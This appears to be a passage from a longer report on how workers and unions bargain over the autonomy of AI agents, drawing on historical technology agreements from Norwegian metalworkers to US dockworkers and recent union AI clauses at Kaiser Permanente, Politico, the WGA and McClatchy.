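AI acted as a *manager* when it directed people's work or made recommendations that everyone expected them to follow. At a multinational chain, someone came in once a week to check that the crew was following the scheduling system. One crew member said the crew would comply for a while, then go back to what they preferred. He also wondered why the same colleague always worked at the bar. To find out, he would need to see how the system assigned work over several weeks, rather than an explanation of one shift.

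A recruiting director could reject his system's recommendations, but he had to justify his decision to his team only when he did. On paper he was an approver, as at L4, but the pressure to agree gave the system more power than its settings did. Lowering the autonomy level wouldn't help him much unless his colleagues also stopped expecting him to defend his disagreements.

Not everyone wanted more freedom to ignore the system. A supply-chain analyst complained that when colleagues did so, it "breaks everything for everyone else". His complaint was fair, because a worker who ignores the system can disrupt the work of colleagues who depend on her.

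Workers in these workplaces remain accountable for outcomes they no longer have the authority to decide, which Lee calls "accountability-authority asymmetry." Kunsman, the engineer at Gusto, also felt responsible for what his agent did, but unlike the bank employees, he could respond by giving it less autonomy.

Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is. Each role also came mainly from one line of work, so some of the differences between roles may reflect differences between hospitals and banks rather than what the AI was allowed to decide. The study did not include the people who had chosen the systems, who might have described the workers' influence differently. It does show that workers can end up in this situation without anyone having planned it. The researchers recommend deciding before deployment where the system will sit in the chain of decisions and who will answer for the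 results. They also recommend asking who has the authority to make that choice.

### How firms limit their own agents

Some employers choose to limit agents' autonomy. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asks companies whether agents may change live computer systems after passing automated tests, without a person's approval. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that in August 2026, 56% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents already allowed this for some changes or were working towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. Only 32% already allowed it. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

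The figure may well have fallen, but a drop of 19 percentage points in a month is suspiciously large. The two surveys used separate groups of volunteers, and the August one had only 140 respondents. A larger share of them had the final say over buying AI than in the earlier survey, but that doesn't explain the drop, because the figure among those buyers alone fell from 88% to 61%.

Companies have a good reason for caution. Among respondents whose organisations tested AI systems before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one system had passed its tests and then caused a failure that affected customers. An insurer with that experience might keep its agent at L4 even without pressure from its staff.

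This kind of caution may give workers the human review they want, but no say over it. The employer can remove the review once the tests improve, and can decide how much time reviewers get until then. The share of Plumb's respondents who expected to keep human review doubled from July to August, but the share who named it as the area of reliability spending that would grow most barely changed, from 31% to 30%. If respondents keep more reviews without paying for more reviewers, each reviewer will have less time to read what they approve.

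## Worker participation and bargaining over technology before AI agents

An employer that limits its AI agents can drop the limits at any time. Workers have sought firmer limits on earlier technology in two ways. Scandinavian unions worked with computer scientists to study and design the systems their members would use. American and British unions bargained over machines that employers had usually already chosen.

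### The Norwegian metalworkers

The Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard and Ole-Johan Dahl created Simula, the first object-oriented programming language. Companies used it to plan their operations, and Nygaard came to worry that his research benefited employers and might harm their workers (Bratteteig, Hannemyr and Kaasboll, *In Memory of Kristen Nygaard*, 2003). In 1967 he began lecturing at the Norwegian unions' school. Meanwhile, local branches of the Iron and Metal Workers' Union were asking their head office what to do about computer-controlled machine tools, but the head office didn't know.

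The union applied to the state research council for money to build knowledge "at least equal" to the employers'. No union had done this before, according to *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009). The committee that handled the application met in the offices of the employers' association, which tried to move the project to a technical institute it was more comfortable with. The union refused, and Nygaard's team began work in January 1971 with union branches at four factories.

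The first plan was to study production-planning systems and write reports. Nygaard soon suspected that shop stewards, who represent workers at their workplace, would not use the reports. That autumn the project redefined its results as union actions that gave members more influence over computer systems. The researchers wrote a textbook, and union branches then investigated their own factories. One assessed a new control system, and another evaluated the plans for a production building. By the time the project ended in 1973, about 120 people had helped write its reports.

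Workers at one plant complained that they had to work overtime on more and more weekends, when they would rather have stayed late on weekdays. Nobody knew why until the project found that the imported production-control system ended each planning period on a Monday, so people had to clear the week's backlog over the weekend. This deadline was a default that nobody at the plant had chosen, and the workers had to find it before they could object to it. The union got it moved to Thursday.

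In 1974 the tyre maker Viking-Askim wanted a computer system to control production, and its local union asked Nygaard for help. The company and the union signed what Elgsaas and Hegna call the world's first data agreement. It gave employees the right to be informed about computer systems and to take part in designing, introducing and using them. The national union and employers' confederations signed a similar framework in 1975, and the government signed one for the public sector. A 1977 law extended the main idea to all Norwegian enterprises.

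Under the national framework, workers could elect *data stewards*, who were shop stewards for computer systems. Data stewards were supposed to learn enough to judge how a system would affect working conditions, because workers had had bad experiences with experts their employers brought in. In an insurance office, a data steward's job would include reading the AI agent's error records, so staff would be less likely to approve whatever managers proposed.

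The data agreements let workers take part in design, which went beyond consultation, but gave them no veto. Elgsaas and Hegna report that Norwegian workplaces mostly introduced computers without conflict in the 1970s and 1980s, and they largely credit the unions' involvement and the law that followed. They may be right, but Elgsaas sat on the metalworkers' steering committee, and the two don't compare Norway with a similar country that had no data agreements. Norway also had low unemployment for most of the period, which makes new machines easier to accept.

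### UTOPIA

Some Scandinavian researchers decided that giving workers a say in how employers used technology wasn't enough. *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2011) quotes the programme for their next project, which described existing technology as increasingly "an insurmountable barrier" to good work. If every system on the market takes the skill out of a job, a union that helps choose the system can only pick the least bad one. Workers negotiating over an AI agent have the same problem, because they can choose only among the autonomy levels the vendor offers.

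UTOPIA, which ran from 1981 to 1986, therefore tried to design the technology itself. Its name is a Swedish acronym for training, technology and products from a skilled worker's perspective. About fifteen people, including computer scientists and members of the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union, worked on laying out newspaper pages and processing images by computer. Swedish state bodies provided most of the money.

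Suitable equipment barely existed, so the team made mock-ups from wood, cardboard and paper. *Co-operative Design*, by Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, who took part, describes a wooden mouse, a cardboard laser printer and pictures of successive screens pasted on the walls. A typographer could make up a page with these and notice what was missing, which is much easier than commenting on a technical specification.

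The team wrote requirements for a system that a Swedish manufacturer was developing, and studied a pilot version of the system's image-processing part at the newspaper *Aftonbladet*. In 1983 the team also published requirements that workers anywhere could make of new technology, and unions used them in negotiations. The project was meant to go beyond bargaining, but it probably helped workers most by giving them better demands to bargain with.

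Bødker and colleagues consider the pilot less important than the methods. Designers around the world now use mock-ups and involve users early, or say they do. But the new Scandinavian model of technological development that the researchers had hoped for didn't emerge. According to Lundin, they blamed a lack of trade union cooperation. Lundin also points out that the conditions were unusual. The state paid for the research, and the project's partners included a state-owned publisher, a Social Democratic newspaper and a newspaper owned by its staff, so few employers elsewhere had any reason to copy it.

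Swedish graphic workers kept their occupations to a much greater extent than those in Britain and the United States, according to an observer Lundin cites from 1990. Fifteen people and one pilot probably don't deserve much of the credit, since Swedish unions were very strong and had new legal rights.

Bødker and colleagues report that in the early 1980s, when the unions were at their strongest, work did not become more rewarding, because managers opposed the unions' ideas about work and unions opposed the managers' technology. By 2000 the unions were weaker, but production had changed in the direction they had suggested, with strong support from top management. The workers' ideas seem to have been good, but employers adopted them when it suited their own interests, which was too late for many of the people who had proposed them.

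### Participation without power

In Britain, Enid Mumford of Manchester Business School developed a method called ETHICS, short for Effective Technical and Human Implementation of Computer-based Systems. A group of future users first identifies problems with the current system and surveys colleagues about job satisfaction. The group then sets technical and social goals, draws up technical and social options separately, and looks for one of each that work well together. In the insurance office, such a group might propose that the agent check invoices on its own while handlers keep talking to claimants.

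Mumford distinguished three degrees of participation. In *consultative* participation, experts design the system after asking the staff. In *representative* participation, some staff join the design group, and in *consensus* participation the whole department is involved throughout. Nygaard had assumed that workers and employers had conflicting interests, whereas Mumford thought good design could usually serve both. That made ETHICS easier for managers to accept, but it gave workers little recourse if managers rejected the group's design.

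Critics came to think that participation in general had gone this way, and some of the Scandinavian pioneers said the same of themselves. Bødker and colleagues write that they "have become more of designers than of politicians". Their work had shifted from struggle, negotiation, vetoes and laws to fostering good relations between workers and managers. In the 1990s they ran a project with managers and staff at a branch of the Danish labour inspectorate. Everybody agreed that training mattered, but participants sometimes had trouble getting time off from their normal work to attend. The researchers concluded that people are easily "seduced by a friendly atmosphere until the real power issues show up".

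Participation became popular again among AI researchers around 2020, and so did criticism of it. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss, Awomolo and Forlano warned of "participation-washing", in which a company calls its system participatory although the participants had little power over it. They distinguished between participation as work, such as labelling a model's training data, participation as consultation, and participation as justice, which requires lasting relationships and a real share of power.

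An insurer could easily do this with an AI agent. It might decide that the agent will refuse claims without a claims handler's involvement, then hold workshops where the handlers choose the wording of the refusal letters. The handlers would have improved the letters, and customers might be grateful. But to find out whether the handlers influenced the agent's autonomy, we'd have to ask what would have happened if they had objected to it.

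### The West Coast docks, 1960

On the US West Coast, the ILWU, the union of longshoremen who load and unload ships, had won rules that limited how much cargo went in each sling, set the size of work gangs, and sometimes required men to handle the same cargo twice. These rules preserved jobs and slowed mechanization.

In 1960 the union gave up most of them in exchange for money. The *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), between the ILWU and the employers' Pacific Maritime Association, let employers change working methods and use labour-saving devices. In return, the employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund guaranteed a minimum number of paid hours to men who lost work because of the new methods, but not to those who lost it because trade was slow. It also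 paid for benefits such as early retirement.

The longshoremen kept some protection against "speed-up", which the agreement defined as an onerous workload on the individual worker. They also kept a right to discuss how many men a new method needed. If the two sides disagreed, the employer's number applied until the dispute procedure reached a final decision. The men had to keep working in the meantime unless there was a genuine danger to health or safety. A stoppage that broke the agreement could cost the fund up to $13,650 a day.

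An arbitrator could therefore overrule the employer, but only after the change, when the gang might already be smaller and the ship might have left port. The right would be much stronger if the old arrangement stayed in place until the arbitrator decided.

The shipping container soon made the new freedom very valuable. It cut the longshore work on a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850, according to Waterfront Action, a fall of 92%. The agreement protected "present fully registered" men, so those with a lesser registration and those who joined later got nothing from the fund. This is a clear case of current workers looking after themselves better than their successors. Carlsson and Stallone's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* (1996) presents the deal as the union's submission to a faster pace of work and a new division among longshoremen. The union's defenders can reply that containers were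 coming anyway and that the men got paid for rules that might soon have been worthless. Both accounts can be true.

The employers' payments into the original fund were due to end after five and a half years, but they still have the freedom to mechanize that they got in return. The current contract forbids the union to interfere with labour-saving devices in much the same words as in 1960, as the Pacific Maritime Association (2025) points out. In 2008 the union also accepted robotic terminals in return for better benefits. Its members have a weekly pay guarantee and the right to maintain and repair the machines.

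The association also cites a study of the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in which paid hours grew more than twice as much at automated terminals as at the others between 2015 and 2021. This is limited evidence about jobs because the automated terminals also handled much more cargo. If they took some of it from the other terminals, their hours could grow while the ports as a whole needed fewer workers.

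### The New York printers, 1974

New York's newspaper printers had even more control over new machines, and by 1965 they had something close to a veto. When the *New York Post* tried to install a typesetting computer in the 1960s, their union demanded half the wage savings, and the publisher gave up the computer, according to Time's *Newsmen v. Printers*. *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* describes how the city's papers bargained away their right to new forms of automation altogether in 1965.

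In July 1974, the printers' union agreed to let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* automate typesetting in exchange for job security for 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The union's members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41, Time reported in *New York Goes Modern*.

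The vote was probably so lopsided because the printers' veto over new machines was losing its value. According to History of Information, they had gone on strike at the *Daily News* that May and found that the paper could print two million copies a day without them. Such a veto depends partly on how much the employer needs the workers who hold it. The printers traded theirs for what they wanted most while it still had value.

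In July 1978, the *Times* produced its last issue on Linotype machines, which cast lines of type from molten metal. The printers with guarantees still had jobs, but their trade was finished and there was no reason to train replacements. The *Daily News* example suggests that claims handlers' veto over an AI agent's autonomy gives them the most bargaining power while the office still can't settle claims without them.

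### British technology agreements

British unions hoped to negotiate general terms for the use of computers before individual employers chose their systems. In 1979 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of unions, published a ten-point checklist for negotiators. It wanted employers to introduce new technology only by agreement, and asked for information, job security, retraining and limits on using computers to monitor workers. The new Conservative government said that such agreements were "best left to negotiation" between employers and unions, though it would welcome those compatible with competitiveness (Hansard, 1979). In November 1980 the main employers' organisation reported that it had been unable to agree a joint statement on new technology with the TUC (Hansard, 1981). Britain therefore got no national framework like Norway's, and unions had to negotiate with each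 employer separately.

The agreements they signed mostly fell short of the checklist. Robin Williams and Fred Steward surveyed those from 1977 to 1983 in *Technology Agreements in Great Britain* (1985) and found that joint control was rare. Employers more often promised to inform and consult the union. They also often promised not to dismiss anyone against their will, which still let them cut jobs by not replacing people who left.

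High unemployment and a hostile government can explain much of this, but perhaps not all. *Workplace Industrial Relations and Technical Change* (Daniel, 1987), based on a national survey of workplaces, found that managers seldom negotiated over new technology and that workers generally supported it anyway. Some unions may have won little control because their members didn't care enough to fight for it.

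### The East and Gulf Coast docks, 2025

The strongest recent agreement covers dockworkers at ports from Maine to Texas, who belong to the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), a different union from the one on the West Coast. They struck for three days in October 2024 and settled on pay before automation, Fortune (2024) reported. The employers' alliance, USMX (2024), complained that the union wanted to restrict technology some ports had used for nearly two decades. In February 2025, nearly 99% of voting members approved a six-year contract that raises top pay from $39 to $63 an hour, Fortune (2025) reported. The contract covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*.

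USMX's *Master Contract* bans fully automated terminals and fully automated equipment for handling containers until 2030. It also bans remotely operated cranes for moving containers between ship and shore. For other new technology, including software, an employer has to go through these steps before it buys anything:

1. It notifies the union in writing of the likely effects on safety, productivity and each type of job, and proposes how many people will work with the technology.
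2. The employer and the local union have 120 days to agree. They can try the technology out during this time, normally for up to 30 days.
3. If they fail, a committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days to settle the matter.
4. If it can't, the dispute goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days. The arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the hearing's end, and the ruling is binding.

Minor changes that don't affect jobs or working hours can skip the procedure if the committee's two chairs agree, and they have 15 days to answer. The union can also demand an audit of technology already in use. An employer found to have broken the rules pays $10,000 a day. If the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union can withhold its labour.

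This is a joint decision about staffing and protection, and the employer has to wait for the result, unlike on the West Coast in 1960. It gives workers less control over whether the technology arrives, because an arbitrator can end the deadlock, although no arbitrator can lift the bans.

The ban on full automation is weaker than it looks, though, because the contract defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction". An ILA leader claimed during the talks that the disputed cranes, which stack containers in the yard, do 95% of their work automatically, according to Recycling Today. The ILA had a reason to exaggerate, but if the figure is roughly right, a machine can do nearly all the work without counting as fully automated. An insurer could comply with a similar rule by having a handler click "approve" on every refusal.

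A more specific clause requires an ILA operator to control a container's vertical and horizontal movement when one of the newly installed yard cranes loads or unloads a ship or serves a truck. The operator can work remotely and with software to help. The clause caps autonomy for particular tasks, and it is the closest precedent in these cases for a limit on an AI agent. It is also much easier to check than a ban on machines without "human interaction", because it names the movements a person must control.

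In return, the union accepted more of these cranes. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reported that the Port of Virginia planned to add 36 to the 116 it had, and that employers would add one job per semi-automated crane, even where the cranes were already in use. The contract guarantees less. It requires at least one operator per new crane while the crane area is serving ships and trucks at the same time, leaves staffing at other times largely to local talks, and keeps the staffing of existing cranes as it was. It is too early to know how the contract will affect the number of jobs.

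The ILA's members also have an older form of compensation. In 1960 an arbitration board ordered New York employers to pay into a fund up to $1 a ton on containers that other workers had packed or emptied away from the pier. The union's member of the board voted against the scale of payments. Employers still pay such royalties, two of which supplement dockworkers' wages. A royalty has an advantage over the fixed sum that the West Coast dockworkers accepted, because it grows as employers use the technology more. An insurer could pay into a staff fund for each claim that its AI agent settles alone.

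### Control or compensation

| Agreement | Workers' control over the technology | What else workers got | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast docks, 1960 | Gave up most work rules, kept a limit on individual workload | $29 million fund, with guaranteed pay | Registered men protected, far less work per ship |
| New York printers, 1974 | Gave up a near-veto | Job security for 1,785 people | Guaranteed printers kept jobs, the trade disappeared |
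| British agreements, from 1979 | Mostly information and consultation | Often no forced dismissals | Employers could still cut jobs as people left |
| East and Gulf Coast docks, 2025 | Some bans and caps, joint decision on staffing | 62% pay rise over six years | Too early to tell |

Only the East and Gulf Coast dockworkers won substantial new limits on the machines. The West Coast longshoremen and the New York printers gave up control in return for money or security, and most British unions never had much control. The Norwegian data agreements gave workers a part in the design but no veto. These are well-known agreements, not a random sample, so we can't infer from them how often workers win control. Unions that lost, or that quietly kept a machine out for ten years, are less likely to have signed a famous contract.

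Workers who want compensation also have reason to seek control, because it gives them something to bargain with. The printers got their guarantees because they could keep the machines out. As in the Coase bargain, that right was valuable even though they sold it. Somebody who never had the right, like the call-centre worker, can't trade it for compensation.

Compensation also suits some losses better than others. A pay guarantee would help the payment clerk, but it wouldn't give the call-centre worker reasons to pass on to customers.

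### Why an agent's level is harder to bargain over

A crane takes years to order and install, and everyone can see whether somebody is driving it. The *Times* took four years to remove its Linotypes after the 1974 agreement. But an employer can change an AI agent's autonomy level in an afternoon, and the payment clerk may not find out until she has no payments left to process.

This makes the purchase of an agent a poor trigger for workers' rights. The insurer might buy an agent that asks before every refusal, complete the procedure with the union, and change the setting a month later. The vendor might change it first, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. The East Coast contract covers software, and its audits could catch some such changes, but it was written mainly with equipment in mind. A rule for agents would need to apply whenever their level of autonomy rises, whoever raises it.

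The procedure would also need to be faster. The deadlines in the East Coast contract add up to 210 days, not counting the arbitration hearing. Anthropic took less than five months to move auto mode from its first preview to the default on most plans. An office that disputed the preview would still have been arguing when the default changed. It would help to agree in advance which changes count as minor, and to keep the old autonomy level until the dispute is over, if the vendor still supports it.

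Workers may also have less bargaining power over an agent. A few dozen dockworkers can hold up a ship full of perishable food. But if claims handlers strike, the insurer can raise the agent to L5 and carry on, perhaps with more mistakes, and may learn that it needs fewer handlers than it thought. The new typesetting equipment gave the *Daily News* the same advantage.

Agents are easier to bargain over in one respect, because a decision about their autonomy can be reversed. Employers were not going to reinstall the Linotypes, so the printers had to get everything they wanted before they agreed. The staff of an insurance office can agree to L4 for three months, look at the complaints, and go back to L3 if there are too many. But they can go back only while the office still has people who know how to judge a claim.

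## Union agreements on AI and what they let workers decide

Unions have signed contracts on AI with hospitals, newspapers, hotels and film studios. Most of these contracts give workers notice of a new tool or a chance to discuss it. A few require a person to check what the AI produces, which in effect limits its autonomy.

### Kaiser Permanente's clause

Kaiser Permanente is a non-profit American health insurer that also runs hospitals and clinics. The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees, including nurses, technicians and service staff. In August 2025, the two sides agreed on a clause about AI. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) calls it the first comprehensive effort by a major healthcare employer and its unions to involve workers in every phase of decisions about AI.

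Pay took much longer to settle. The unions went on strike for five days in October 2025, and one of them struck again for about a month in early 2026. By April 2026, their members had ratified 52 contracts covering more than 61,000 employees, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026). The AI clause is an addendum to the local contracts. The strikes were about pay, so they provide little evidence of how hard either side would have fought over AI.

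*AI and Technology* (2025), the clause from Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, comes closest to addressing the autonomy level in a sentence about patient care. AI should support clinicians' judgment and the work of other professionals, "with human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate". The sentence doesn't specify who must evaluate the AI or who decides what is appropriate. An agent that waits for a nurse to approve each message to a patient (L4) would comply, and one that sends the messages by itself (L5) arguably would too, as long as somebody could switch it off.

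The wording is vague partly because the negotiators disagreed about when staff may override an AI system. Managers pointed out that the law already requires licensed clinicians to make their own decisions and holds them accountable. Union negotiators asked about their many members who have no licence but still know when a recommendation is wrong. The clause refers to "professional practice" as well as clinical judgment so that it covers staff outside clinical roles. Kochan and colleagues conclude that this part of the agreement sets no clear, enforceable limits.

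### A task force that recommends

The agreement creates a national task force with five members from the unions and five from management. The task force hears about planned AI projects that affect two or more of Kaiser's regions, discusses them, and recommends how to develop and introduce them. Either side can bring up the use of AI in hiring, performance reviews or discipline.

The task force has equal numbers from each side, but it can only advise. The agreement doesn't oblige Kaiser to follow its recommendations or wait for them, and it includes no procedure for breaking a tie because a tie would have no consequences. On training, the task force may only identify what staff need, and other departments write the plans. The local unions keep whatever rights they already had to be notified of a change and to bargain over its effects. Kaiser must also tell them, following local practice, about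 new AI that monitors productivity or performance.

Consultation works better when the people who make the decisions attend. Kochan and colleagues urge Kaiser to appoint the executives who choose its technology. Few such managers took part in the negotiations, and some union negotiators wondered who made the technology choices.

The other half of the agreement concerns *unit-based teams*, groups of frontline staff and managers, often with doctors, who meet to improve how their department works. Kaiser has more than 3,500 of them. The agreement gives them training in spotting problems that technology could solve and a better database for sharing their ideas. A team could suggest that an agent take over appointment reminders, for example, but the agreement gives the team no power to stop an agent or lower its autonomy level.

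Kaiser's staff may nevertheless share what they know more freely than most workers would, because they have less reason to fear losing their jobs as a result. A separate agreement from the early years of the company's partnership with its unions protects them from layoffs when technology changes their work. If the unit-based teams produce good ideas, that older agreement may be part of the reason.

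### What counts as early

The negotiators disagreed most sharply over involving workers "at inception". For the unions, this meant when someone first defines a problem and considers how to solve it. Managers sometimes suggested that the earliest realistic point was the start of implementation planning, when Kaiser would already have chosen the product.

The managers had some good reasons not to promise workers involvement from inception. Kaiser's regions buy much of their technology separately, purchases can be confidential, and a pilot can begin in almost any department. One manager warned that putting such a promise in the contract would produce many grievances, because nobody could say exactly when inception was. But by the time Kaiser plans the implementation, the vendor has already fixed the range of autonomy levels, and staff can only choose within it.

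The final text is a compromise. It commits Kaiser to include employees' input across the life of a technology, and says that this "may include" identifying the problem. It also describes the task force as a place for early engagement, but sets no date or stage by which that has to happen.

The unions also asked for a list of the AI tools Kaiser already uses, and managers replied that this might not be feasible. That may be true of such a decentralised company, but the lack of a list is a serious obstacle, because staff can't negotiate over how much an agent may do alone if they don't know it exists.

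Thomas Kochan, an MIT professor, advised both sides before he studied them. In late 2024 he suggested to the unions' leaders, and then to a joint committee, that they set up a special negotiating group on AI and consider a framework for involving workers in four phases of a project. They set up the group, and its members drew on the framework. Kochan and his co-authors then switched to observing, although he repeated his presentation to the group because both sides asked him to. The researchers sat in on the unions' private meetings but not on management's, and both sides could suggest changes to a draft of the study.

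The study discloses all this. Its praise for the agreement comes partly from someone whose ideas the negotiators used, so I would give more weight to its criticisms, which he had less reason to make. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*, a summary by his university, is less careful. It lists as a finding that frontline workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives reassured them. In the study, union negotiators claimed this and managers seemed to accept it, but nobody tested it.

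### Politico and Ziff Davis

Journalists at Politico, an American political news company, have a stronger contract, which dates from 2024. It requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI the company uses in newsgathering must also meet its ethical standards and have human oversight.

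In November 2025, an arbitrator ruled that Politico had launched two AI products without following these rules. The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) gives the union's account. One product published live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on the home page, without human editing. The other wrote 500-word policy reports for subscribers, which cited journalists' work and contained what the arbitrator called "glaring errors". On Feng's scale, both ran at about L5, while the contract required a lower level.

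After months of further talks, Politico agreed to close the report builder and never revive the summaries, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief had said they respected the arbitrator's decision, Press Gazette reported.

The union clearly won, but the ruling came 15 months after the journalists filed their grievances in August 2024. By then the convention was long over, and readers had seen the mistakes. The arbitrator also limited his criticism to AI "as used in these instances", so Politico could still introduce a similar product if it gave notice, bargained and involved an editor.

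According to Nieman Lab, the 2024 union contract at Ziff Davis, a digital publisher, doesn't restrict which editorial jobs AI may do, and would even let it draft whole articles. But AI may generate content only at the direction of people with editing responsibilities, who must review it before publication. The contract effectively caps AI's autonomy, and staff can use AI as much or as little as they like within that limit.

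Unlike Kaiser's clause, the Ziff Davis cap also specifies who does the checking, but it assigns the job to an editor rather than the reporter whose beat the article covers. An equivalent rule in the insurance office might let a team leader approve the agent's refusals without the claims handlers ever seeing them. The handlers would have no more say than before, even though customers would have their human review.

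Kochan and colleagues describe company-wide technology agreements between UNITE HERE, the union for hotel and casino workers, and major operators. A similar agreement with the catering company Aramark provides a framework for local talks at convention centres, ballparks and other venues. Combining a company-wide agreement with local talks could suit AI agents. An insurer, for example, probably buys one agent for all its offices, but the staff in each office know which local claims it gets wrong.

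### The screenwriters' right to refuse

American screenwriters have an individual right instead of a collective one. When they went on strike in 2023, the film studios' first offer on AI was an annual meeting to discuss advances in technology, according to The Authors Guild's *WGA agreement introduces key protections for TV and film writers against AI*. The strike ended with binding rules. A studio can't require a writer to use AI software, according to the union's summary of the contract for its members (WGA, 2023). A writer may choose to use it with the studio's consent.

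So either the writer or the studio can insist on less AI in the writer's own work, but neither can impose more. This protects writers who dislike the software and studios that worry about who owns its output. A few settings in Anthropic's coding agent work the same way.

However, the right covers only the writer's own work. A studio can still generate material with AI and give it to her, as long as it discloses where the material came from. Other rules in the contract protect her credit by not counting AI-generated text as source material. A claims handler with the same right could refuse to work with the agent, but the insurer could still let the agent reject claims without her. The right would not help the payment clerk, who wouldn't use the agent in the first place.

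In April 2026 the writers ratified a new contract by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). The union's main aim was to rescue its health fund. According to WGA's summary, the contract keeps the 2023 rules on AI, including writers' right to refuse AI in their own work, and adds a rule about training. A studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must notify the union in writing, but the union can only ask to discuss the licence, including payment.

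### McClatchy's Content Scaling Agent

McClatchy owns about 30 American newspapers, including the *Miami Herald* and the *Sacramento Bee*. In 2026 it introduced the Content Scaling Agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude and rewrites articles that its reporters have already published. According to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*, a user gives the tool one or more articles and picks up to five target audiences, and the tool can produce a bulleted summary, a video script, or an explainer with phrases that should rank well on Google. It cut a *Herald* story of nearly 1,100 words about a supermarket's weighing scales to a 212-word summary.

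McClatchy's instructions require a person to review each piece before publication, so the tool has little autonomy despite its name, and a cap like Ziff Davis's would hardly have affected it. The reporters objected to what the company did with their work, and often they weren't the ones using the tool. Like the call-centre worker in the insurance office, they had to answer to the public for what somebody else had told the AI to do. Ariane Lange, a reporter at the *Bee* who interviews families of people killed in traffic, told Columbia Journalism Review (*Fighting the Machine*, 2026) that she now has to explain to them that her employer might feed their story to a chatbot.

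Colleagues at the Tacoma *News Tribune* found a copy of a light-hearted story about a golden retriever in a motorcycle sidecar in which whole paragraphs had been subtly rewritten, Columbia Journalism Review reported. In talks with McClatchy, the union in Washington State had asked for clear labels, human review and a guarantee that AI wouldn't replace reporters, according to The Stranger's *The McClatchy News Group Is Pushing AI*. No one in the talks had proposed banning AI altogether.

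Many of the unions' contracts require advance notice of new technology, normally 30 days. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that staff at the *Bee* instead found out when an editor asked a reporter to check an AI summary of her own article. Unions at several papers filed grievances. Many reporters also refused to let the company put their names on the rewritten articles, and managers in many newsrooms respected this.

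The right to withhold a byline gives reporters control only over their names. Kathy Vetter, a McClatchy executive, told staff that the company owned their work and would use it whether or not they agreed to the credit, according to people familiar with the meeting. Reporters at the *Idaho Statesman* feared that if they withheld their bylines, they would fall behind in page views, which their managers track.

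Even this limited right depended on having a union. At the *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania, which had no union, rewritten stories named the original reporter. All seven of its journalists then asked the company to recognise a union, according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI*. By August they had a contract that let them withhold their bylines from AI-assisted stories without penalty.

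The unions in Washington State and Idaho had won more than that in July. Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy's post-layoff future* reports that their contract bars the company from using AI to replace staff or impersonate journalists, and from disciplining anyone for a chatbot's mistakes. The rule on discipline follows the argument from responsibility, which holds that workers shouldn't be blamed for outcomes they don't control.

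On 10 September, McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised workers at 17 publications, about 40% of those in the union, according to The NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026). Ten of the *Statesman*'s 22 union members lost their jobs, two months after ratifying a contract that was supposed to stop AI from replacing them.

It is unclear whether the company broke that contract. McClatchy didn't blame AI for the layoffs, but it told the Idaho union that an inability to pay wages wasn't the reason for them. Bryan Clark, a laid-off columnist, said the union would go to arbitration if AI took over the work of those who lost their jobs. Executives have since told staff that local journalism is no longer a viable business model, and the company plans to rebuild itself around AI, according to Editor and Publisher's *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild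 itself around AI*. This makes a link between AI and the layoffs more plausible, but an arbitrator would want to know which work AI now does and who used to do it.

The contract at the *Bee* would be even harder to enforce, because it bars only layoffs that result *directly* from AI. An employer can cut jobs in September, give its strategy as the reason, and expand its use of AI in the spring. The job guarantee that New York's printers won in 1974 was better because nobody had to prove that a machine had caused a layoff.

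### Employers who won't put it in the contract

Some employers require human review of AI but refuse to put that rule in a union contract. The *New York Times* already forbids its newsroom to use generative AI without human guidance and review. In talks in April 2026, management struck out or altered most of the union's proposals on AI, including a clause requiring human oversight of any use of the technology. The company told Columbia Journalism Review that it favours safeguards but wants the flexibility to change them as the technology develops. It did offer not to create digital replicas of reporters' faces or voices without their consent.

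ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom, took much the same position, and its union held a one-day strike that month. Tyson Evans, an executive there, said it was too soon to know how the tools would develop, so guarantees did not belong in a multi-year contract.

He has a point about rules that depend on what a particular tool can do. A clause from early 2025 that limited AI to correcting spelling would look odd by now. But a requirement that an editor read each article before publication doesn't go out of date in the same way, and if it did, the two sides could agree to change it. The employers want to keep the ability to change it without the union's agreement.

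A few unions have tried to go further. Staff at EdSource, which covers education in California, demanded that any generative AI tool in the newsroom need approval from their union as well as management, which would have given the union a veto.

### The Hyundai robots

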